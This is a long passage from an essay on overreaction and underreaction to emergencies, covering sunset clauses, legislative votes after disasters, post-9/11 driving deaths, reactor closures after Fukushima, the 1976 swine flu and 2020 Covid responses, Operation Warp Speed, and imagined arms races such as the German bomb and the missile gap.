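People still disagree about how much repeal would achieve. Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the law beyond any reasonable reading. Goldsmith thinks the law matters less than it did because the United States now holds very few detainees, some of the terrorist groups have faded, Congress has approved the continuing war by other means, and presidents have developed broad theories of what the Constitution lets them do without Congress. If Goldsmith is right about that last point, repeal could leave presidents almost as free in practice to use force as they are now.

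### What the expiry dates achieved

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must therefore win a majority to keep the power, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it.

Under the Patriot Act's sunset clauses, 16 sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Critics in Congress had accepted the Act's renewal "with only minor changes", according to The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006). Congress set a new expiry date for the other two sections, which covered business records (section 215) and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and kept extending them until 2015.

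The deadline made a difference after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the bulk collection of phone records under section 215. An independent oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The two powers expired on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them the next day in the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a new version, and this time Congress did not restore them. Officials could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

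The sunset clause gave Congress a chance to reconsider section 215, but not the information to do it well. When members voted in March 2006, they did not know how the government would use the section, and the secret programme began under it two months later. By 2015 members knew about the programme, and opponents could block renewal by refusing to agree. A sunset clause on a secret power therefore depends heavily on leaks or on inspectors who can see classified files.

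Britain also abandoned its 28-day limit, and did so faster. The government had to ask Parliament to renew it every year. In 2008 Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, tried to raise it to 42 days. The Commons approved the increase by nine votes, but the House of Lords rejected it and Brown dropped the plan. The coalition government that took office in 2010 let the 28-day power lapse in January 2011, which returned the limit to 14 days, and Parliament made that permanent in 2012. Police had held only 11 people for longer than 14 days, none of them after mid-2007. That suggests the extra 14 days were seldom needed and that 90 days would have been a serious overreaction, though nobody can be sure how long police would have needed if there had been more or worse plots.

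Even here the power did not return to its starting point. Before 2004 the limit had been seven days.

Vermeule was right that urgency doesn't give an executive everything it wants when the legislature votes. But his study ended in 2008, and much of what went wrong with the American laws came later or in secret, through how they were interpreted rather than through their text. The ratchet thesis is too broad if it means that governments always keep the powers they gain in an emergency, since Britain gave up its 28-day power and Congress let two Patriot Act powers lapse. In these cases, powers lasted unless the law required a vote to renew them. Three statutes are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a frightened legislature can protect itself by attaching a short expiry date and an independent inspector to the laws it passes.

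### Voting after environmental disasters

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) tested whether members of the US House of Representatives vote for almost any safety bill after a disaster, as critics of panic would expect. The study used five events: Love Canal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), the gas leak at Bhopal in India (1984) and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska (1989).

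Kahn took 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002 and picked out 15 that were tied to these disasters and came soon after them. He then compared each member's votes on those 15 with their other environmental votes, allowing for differences between years. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on a bill tied to a disaster. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, perhaps to avoid offending either industry or worried constituents.

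Kahn's explanation is that disasters change which bills come to a vote, because committed environmentalists see an opening and propose more ambitious measures than usual. Sponsors of the disaster bills had taken the environmentalist side in about 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn accounted for this difference, using slightly fewer years of data, the effect shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, which was not statistically significant.

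Support also varied widely around the average, depending on the event. Members were 15 points more likely to support bills tied to Love Canal, which led to the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, but 27 points less likely to support those tied to Chernobyl. Kahn also compared votes from 1975 and 1987, before and after the nuclear accidents, on making the industry liable for more of the damage an accident causes. Of 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the change to opposing it, and only 5 switched the other way.

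But Kahn's sample leaves out some of the easiest votes, because it came from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that scores politicians on contested issues. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, the House passed the final bill on oil-spill liability by 375 votes to 5. After Three Mile Island, the House approved more money for training nuclear inspectors by 350 to 10. Kahn has therefore shown that disasters don't make legislators accept the most demanding proposals. Disasters may well make moderate ones easier to pass, given that Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975.

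Disasters may also have a stronger effect on legislators whose own districts are hit. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* finds that members of Congress whose districts were hit by a hurricane between 1989 and 2014 became more likely to support environmental regulation in the following year, and that the change lasted. The change came mainly from members with safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records. Those who changed tended to lose votes at the next election, so the shift is hard to explain as pandering to frightened voters.

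### Driving instead of flying

A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, even though it is much safer than driving for a long journey. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied this response, called the danger they were avoiding a "dread risk", an unlikely event that kills many people at once.

In a 2004 article, Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that an extra 353 people had died, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked aircraft. Driving had increased most on rural interstate highways, as one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,600 extra deaths.

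Other estimates are higher. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and longer-term trends, and estimated 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.

The totals are sensitive to the method because they are small compared with ordinary road deaths. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, so 1,600 is less than 4% of a normal year, and a slightly different estimate of how many would have died anyway can change it a lot. The psychologist Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) also questioned whether extra driving was the cause. They found no unusual nationwide rise in driving, but they did find more fatal crashes in the north-east, near the attacks, and more citations for alcohol and drugs in those crashes. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier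 replied in 2012 with figures for each state, which showed that driving had risen more in states with plenty of highways, and that deaths had risen more in states where driving had risen more. Both explanations could be partly right.

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, by contrast, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while, but the psychologist Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or in fatal crashes. Avoiding a dreaded risk causes extra deaths only if people switch to something more dangerous.

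Whether the Americans who drove instead of flying after 11 September 2001 were overreacting depends on how likely further attacks were. The transport researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. In the first weeks nobody could rule out another attack, but a monthly series was never likely, and by the following summer the evidence against one was strong.

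Government policy added to the effect. In a 2007 article, Blalock and his co-authors estimated that the new screening of checked baggage cut air travel by about 6%, because it made flying slower and less convenient. They calculated that the resulting extra driving killed about 129 people in the last three months of 2002. Their estimate is uncertain for the same reasons as the others, and any attacks that screening prevented would have to be weighed against these deaths. But officials who judge a security rule only by its effect on terrorism will miss deaths like these.

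### Closing reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have counted more than 2,300 deaths from causes such as the strain of displacement in the evacuation, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes.

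Japan then stopped using nuclear power, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Reactors closed one by one for routine inspections and did not reopen, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total would be about 4,500.

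Nothing had gone wrong at Germany's reactors, and the country has no comparable risk of tsunamis. Three days after the earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent decision to let nuclear plants run for longer, and the government soon shut eight of the country's 17 reactors. The last three closed in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the system would have run without the closures, and found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An early version of their paper put the extra deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year. The published version (2022) puts the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

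The largest figure comes from Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019), who estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Jarvis and his co-authors asked only what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Because the two studies considered different scenarios, the researchers disagree less than a direct comparison of their totals would suggest.

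Such estimates count the deaths caused by closing reactors, but a fair judgement must also count the accidents that closure prevented. Suppose a country's closures cause 1,100 deaths a year, and a severe accident would kill 10,000 people. Closure then saves lives overall only if the chance of such an accident is above 11% a year, or about one accident every nine years. That rate is implausibly high, even for an accident many times deadlier than Fukushima. Lost land and clean-up costs strengthen the case for closure, but probably not enough to reverse the result for Germany.

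The case against Japan is weaker. The accident had exposed poor safety standards and a regulator too close to the industry, so closing reactors for safety checks was reasonable. If Japan overreacted, it was by keeping sound reactors closed for years. Part of the harm came from how the government managed the electricity shortage. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that its energy-saving campaigns increased deaths on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

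Germany's choice also had causes other than fear. A previous government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. A large anti-nuclear movement had campaigned for decades. As in Tushnet's account of emergency laws, the accident gave an existing proposal the support it needed.

### When a crisis improves the rules

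Other countries kept their reactors after Fukushima. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, required its plants to add protected emergency equipment and set up a rapid-response force that could restore power and cooling at any site. These measures reduced the danger the accident had revealed without adding pollution from coal.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses like these across industrial democracies, using ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The editors find no standard reaction to a crisis. Some governments made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction, while others tightened standards, required more disclosure, changed companies' incentives or reorganised the regulators. Responses varied so much partly because a crisis often brought new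 evidence about a risk as well as new fear of it.

Some of the clearest improvements came in offshore oil. In July 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The British government asked a judge, Lord Cullen, to investigate, and he took more than two years. He recommended moving responsibility for safety away from the energy department, which also promoted oil production. He also wanted each operator to show in a written "safety case" that it had identified and controlled the main hazards on its platform, instead of merely complying with detailed rules. The government accepted all his recommendations.

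The United States had a similar conflict of interest until 2010, with one agency both collecting revenue from drilling and policing its safety. The government split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that year, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. This fits Matejova's argument in *Silver Linings* that major oil spills can expose failing institutions and force them to change. The earlier Exxon Valdez spill had broken the deadlock over liability and led to a law requiring double hulls on tankers. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply afterwards, but they were also falling worldwide, so the law accounts for only part of the decline.

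Nuclear accidents and financial crises have also produced useful reforms. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up an institute through which they could inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one would damage them all. After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules required banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which helps them absorb losses.

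These cases show that alarm can lead to better rules, but not how often it does. The book starts from crises, so it can't show how regulation would have developed without them, and whether a reform was an improvement is partly a judgement made in hindsight. The book's evidence is most useful for understanding what separates good responses from bad ones. The editors recommend permanent bodies of expert investigators to establish the causes of disasters and propose changes, much as American accident investigators already do for aviation.

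Careful investigation takes time, however, and public attention fades. Kahn found that newspaper coverage of the disasters he studied fell to almost nothing within three years. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings during the Congress in session at the time of the accident, but only three times during the one that began eight years later. Lord Cullen's report came 28 months after the explosion and still changed the law. A five-year investigation might have been more thorough but had much less effect.

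## Acting too early and too late in epidemics

Governments usually have to decide how to respond to an epidemic before they know how bad it will be, and they have acted both too early and too late. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came. In early 2020 the British government was slow to act while Covid-19 spread.

### From Fort Dix to the White House

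In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in the dead man and three others.

The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed, on thin evidence, that a pandemic came roughly every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. But the outbreak stayed small. By early March investigators had counted one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus without falling seriously ill. They found no person-to-person spread anywhere else in the world.

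*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs the US response to swine flu in 1976 from official files and interviews. CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and few expected a severe one. They kept these figures to themselves because they considered them personal judgement, not science. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memo that widespread swine flu was a "strong possibility" and listed the 1918 death toll among the facts. On 15 March David Mathews, then health secretary, told the president's budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

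In five days, officials had gone from describing a modest chance of a probably mild epidemic to predicting a certain catastrophe. Mathews later explained that if experts called the probability unknown, it had to be greater than zero, and "that's enough for action". This reasoning is close to what Sunstein called probability neglect, but Mathews was also thinking about blame. He did not believe a politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to spend money on.

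On 24 March, President Ford asked a group of scientists whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Ford then walked to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### One deadline for two decisions

Part of the hurry was justified. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar, who had led the programme, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the roosters were due for slaughter, after which the industry could not have resumed production for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to decide whether to make a vaccine.

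The US government could have ordered swine flu vaccine in March 1976 and decided later whether to use it. In his memo, David Sencer, the director of the CDC, instead treated production, planning and mass vaccination as a single decision, "go or no go". At the meeting on 10 March, one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer.

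The CDC argued against stockpiling vaccine because a vaccinated person needed two weeks to become immune and most state campaigns would take two or three months, while air travellers might spread the virus across the country in less than two months. Some sceptical state officials replied that they could vaccinate their people in six weeks or two months if swine flu returned.

The choice depended on how many lives a stockpile would save and how likely a pandemic was. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 Americans, vaccinating everyone beforehand would save 50,000, and vaccinating from a stockpile after a second outbreak would save 40,000. Suppose also that the vaccine would kill 100 people out of 200 million, about the rate officials later estimated. Vaccinating beforehand then saves more lives only if the chance of a pandemic is above roughly 1%. If CDC was right about how fast the virus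 would travel, and a stockpile would save only 20,000, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

Given the advisers' private estimates of 2% to 20%, planning in March to vaccinate everyone was defensible. But those estimates should have fallen by late June, because no swine flu had turned up anywhere, including the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, now argued for stockpiling the vaccine and training volunteers. A clear majority of the advisers voted to continue, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change.

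### Haste and the missing trigger

The rush directly caused some of the programme's troubles. Tying vaccination to the egg deadline left everyone from Sencer to Ford two weeks to examine a plan to inject 200 million people. Officials assumed that one dose would be enough for children. The day after Ford's announcement, outside scientists asked for two-dose trials, but the planners did not include any. The trials they did run showed that a single dose worked badly in children, and the eventual supply of the right vaccine was enough for about one child in twelve.

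Officials also accepted casual assurances that ordinary contracts would deal with injury claims. In June insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine without coverage. Congress changed the law in August, after an outbreak of what became known as Legionnaires' disease raised fears that swine flu had arrived. Vaccination began on 1 October instead of in July.

Failing to stop the vaccination programme was a different kind of mistake. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended fixed points for re-evaluating any programme based on very limited scientific data. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg say that fixed dates alone would not have helped. Ford had announced no conditions in March, and his officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.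 Without a probability estimate or a list of assumptions to check against new evidence, he had no grounds for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine and prepared the clinics, but begun mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size.

More time or a trigger might not have fixed every problem. Neustadt and Fineberg also blame overconfidence in theories built on little evidence and the health officials' wish to show the country what preventive medicine could do, both of which can persist for years without any alarm.

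### Forty million vaccinations

Between 1 October and 16 December 1976 the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign had in a season. In the second week three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. In any mass vaccination some elderly people will die of other causes within a day of their shot, but CDC had not warned the public to expect this.

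In late November doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that can kill though most people recover, in vaccinated patients. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or a little under 400 extra cases among 40 million vaccinated people. An early estimate of one death from the syndrome per 2 million vaccinated people implies about 20 deaths.

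The government suspended the programme on 16 December. All autumn, doctors had found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

Sencer and Millar point out that in a real epidemic the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this risk, but that is a good reason to have waited for signs of an epidemic. Sencer has a personal stake in the defence, since Califano removed him from his post in February 1977. He and Millar maintain that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate". They also say that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, since it cited the death toll.

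### Britain in March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late". Limited testing hid how far the virus had spread, and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared made the threat seem smaller. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. On 16 March ministers advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and on 23 March they ordered a lockdown. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

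A week's delay matters a great deal when infections multiply. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. It will grow about fivefold each week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), to about 5,000 after one week and 25,000 after two. The first week of delay therefore adds about 4,000 infections and the second about 20,000. The earlier break-even calculation used a single expected loss for a month's delay, but here each week of delay adds about five times as many infections as the week before.

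Delaying a lockdown can make it longer. If infections double every three days, a week's delay lets them grow from 1,000 to about 5,000. If the lockdown then halves infections every two weeks, getting back to 1,000 takes nearly five extra weeks of lockdown. Officials also learn about infections late. If the latest figures reflect infections from 12 days ago, infections have since doubled four times, to 16 times the reported number.

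### Where the 23,000 came from

The inquiry said that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It took the percentage from a paper by Knock and co-authors and from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and calculated the 23,000 figure itself.

The figure soon drew criticism. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, complained that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The statistics regulator partly agreed. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the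 lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the combined effect of taking both steps a week sooner, not of an earlier lockdown alone.

Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He did not think the point about voluntary measures changed anything, because Hallett had relied on all the evidence and used the model only as an illustration. This reasoning supports her conclusion about timing more than the number.

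Other critics doubt that the lockdown ended the epidemic's growth. Wood, Wit and colleagues, who are statisticians and other researchers, note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, only 18 days after the lockdown began on 23 March. People who died of Covid-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier or more, so infections may have started to fall before the lockdown. The journalist Simmons makes a similar argument in *The Spectator*, citing phone data showing that people were already staying at home. He also cites Sweden, which had no general lockdown but whose first wave followed a path like Britain's. However, Sweden had several times as many deaths per person as Norway or Finland.

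If people were already cutting their contacts, that would help explain why the model's figure was only 48%. If infections had kept doubling every three days, acting a week sooner would have prevented about 80% of them.

These objections count against compulsion more than against acting early. If the voluntary measures of 16 March caused most of the reduction in transmission, introducing them on 9 March could have saved many lives with a shorter lockdown or none. The inquiry likewise judged that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary.

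Any verdict on March 2020 can reasonably be questioned as hindsight, because officials knew little about the virus, but this is less of a problem for verdicts on that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In England, ministers imposed weak measures despite warnings, then a second national lockdown on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local rules quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. These events are better evidence of underreaction than the model is, because the advice was on record before anyone knew the result.

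### Schools

Governments that acted late could still keep a measure too long. England closed its schools to most pupils in March 2020 and did not bring everyone back until September, two months after reopening pubs. It closed them again from January to March 2021. Some American school districts did not return to full-time classes until autumn 2021.

Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils lost about 35% of a normal year's learning during the Covid-19 pandemic. Poorer children lost more, and pupils had not caught up by 2022. The estimate covers all the pandemic's disruptions to learning, so school closures may not account for the whole loss.

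Sweden provides some of the best evidence on what school closures achieved, because in spring 2020 it moved teaching online for pupils over 16 but kept schools open for younger ones. The economist Jonas Vlachos and his colleagues (2021) compared the parents and teachers of the two groups. Parents whose children still went to school had slightly higher odds of a positive test (about 17%) than those whose children studied online. Teachers in the open schools were about twice as likely to become infected as those who taught online. Closures prevented infections, but better protection for teachers might have prevented many of the same ones.

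Closing schools in March 2020 was a sensible precaution. Children had been the main spreaders in earlier flu pandemics, and nobody yet knew whether this was true of Covid-19. The longer closures are much harder to defend, especially after Denmark reopened its primary schools in April without a surge in cases. The inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the first lockdown. As with swine flu, officials had made an urgent decision without saying what evidence would lead them to reverse it.

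### Buying time with money

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020, was as hurried as the swine flu programme but much better designed. The health and defence departments began it in May, and regulators authorised two vaccines that December. Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Vaccine developers usually finish one step before paying for the next, so that they don't waste money on a vaccine that fails. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies in the programme overlapped the steps instead, combining clinical trial phases or running them at the same time, and starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished.

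Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of working, its trial takes six months, and producing the first large supply takes another six months and costs $1 billion. A company that waits for the trial result spends $0.5 billion on production on average, and has a supply after a year if the vaccine works. A company that starts production alongside the trial always spends $1 billion but has its supply after six months. The extra $0.5 billion buys a 50% chance of getting the vaccine half a year sooner. The government paid because this is a very good bargain for a country in a pandemic, though a bad one for most companies.

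The programme also backed six vaccines that used different technologies. If each had a 50% chance of working, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would work would have been 98%. Their chances were actually linked, because all six targeted the same part of the virus, but using different technologies made it less likely that one flaw would make them all fail. The effort to develop, make and buy vaccines cost more than $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in Rappler.

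The government risked money by manufacturing vaccines before the trial results were in, but it mostly avoided risking lives, because the public got no vaccine until it had passed trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Sencer could have separated production from use in the same way. Trials of that size still can't detect a side effect as rare as Guillain-Barré syndrome was in 1976. In April 2021 regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients. They reviewed the evidence and allowed it again ten days later with a warning.

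Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines saved 14.4 million lives worldwide in their first year, while John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated 2.5 million up to 2024. Warp Speed was not responsible for all of these, because Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without its research money, though with a large advance order. Even if the program accounted for only a small share of the lower estimate, $30 billion would be a low price for the lives saved.

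The programme performed less well once the vaccines existed. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million. They had spent heavily on making doses and much less on helping states give them.

### Which other dangers grow this way

The doubling calculation applies only to an outbreak that is already growing. By March 2020 Covid-19 cases were rising fast in Italy and Britain, so officials could estimate the growth rate. In March 1976 CDC feared that swine flu would spread faster than any vaccination campaign could. But the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix and nobody could find it elsewhere, so CDC's case for haste relied on an assumed speed of spread.

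Some dangers outside medicine multiply even faster. In January 2003, infections by a computer worm called Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. No committee can meet in that time, so only decisions made beforehand can help. Bank runs are slower but similar, because each withdrawal frightens other customers into withdrawing their money too.

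For many other threats, delay doesn't multiply the harm as it does in an epidemic. The chance of a terrorist attack or a reactor accident is usually about the same from one month to the next, so delaying a safety rule by two months adds roughly twice as much risk as delaying it by one. Greenhouse gases accumulate, which makes long delays harmful, but a year's delay adds something like another year's emissions and does not multiply the total by five.

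AI risks may or may not grow the way epidemics do. An AI program that copied itself from computer to computer would spread like a worm, and waiting a day to respond could be disastrous. Rapid improvement in AI models is different, because a model that scores twice as well on a test does not necessarily do twice as much harm. Anyone who compares AI to an epidemic should therefore be able to say what is doubling and whether acting early would slow it.

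## Fear of losing a race

People who fear a technology usually want to restrict it, but those who fear that a rival will get it first want to build it faster and drop whatever slows the work down. Race framing presents a technology as a contest in which the main danger is that somebody else wins. The typical overreaction is then to rush to build a dangerous weapon when no rival is close to having one.

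In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argues that some of the most capable scientists of their generation in the United States twice mistakenly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy.

### The German bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, and Szilárd came to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter warning of the danger and urging him to support American research. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American national income.

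For most of the Manhattan Project, the United States had no competitor in the race to build a bomb. Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The project would also have required materials and workers that other weapons factories needed.

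Nobody in Washington knew this in 1942. One reader of Belfield's essay objected that the scientists were right to start because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible, and Belfield agrees that their choice was defensible at the time. His criticism applies better to what happened after the evidence improved. In autumn 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling the others why. That November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were years from a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

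Starting a race and staying in it are separate decisions. Suppose a crash programme adds 10 units of danger but prevents a loss of 100 units if a rival is racing. A government that puts the chance of a rival programme at 30% should start, even though there is a 70% chance that it is racing alone. Suppose also that spying, which adds 1 unit of danger, could reveal whether the rival is racing before work had to begin. The government would then run the programme only if it was needed, and the expected danger would fall from 10 units to 4. If the answer came halfway through the programme, the expected danger would still fall to 7.5 units, provided the government was willing to stop when it learned there was no rival.

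Belfield also suggests that the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, which is much harder to establish. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it did so with a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, so the date is weak evidence of how long the weapon would have taken without an American programme.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. By summer 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground,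 leaving the United States unable to strike back.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his first summer there, he worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

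By the autumn of 1961, new intelligence had shown that the missile gap was imaginary. Ellsberg recalled that the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site, while the Americans had about 40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

Officials had earlier reasons to doubt the missile gap. The Army and Navy disputed the high estimates, but their views had little influence. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a build-up, produced the highest estimates. American spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, though they had covered only part of the country. Satellites began to photograph the rest in August 1960. The government then classified the new estimate above "top secret", which slowed the correction because most of the people who had believed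 in the gap could not read it.

As with the German bomb, learning that the fear was mistaken did not stop the programme. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. A project begun out of fear soon has contractors, commanders and voters who depend on it. Robert Higgs makes a similar argument about new agencies.

Belfield is less convincing about the Soviet reaction. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Belfield treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced the test several days before the speech.

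Another reader pointed out that two cases cannot show how often governments imagine races. Belfield replied that he meant them as cautionary tales and had not tried to determine which mistake is more common. He mentions mistakes in both directions. American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the main type. American officials also thought the Soviet Union would need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

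The Soviet biological weapons programme can support both sides of the argument. Soviet leaders expanded it in the 1970s partly because they assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had given up its programme, so the Soviet Union was racing alone. But the Soviet Union hid most of its work from the West until a senior scientist defected in 1989, so an American official who saw no sign of a Soviet programme in 1980 would have been wrong to conclude that there wasn't one.

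### A race in which nobody panics

A race can be dangerous even if everyone in it is calm and well informed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

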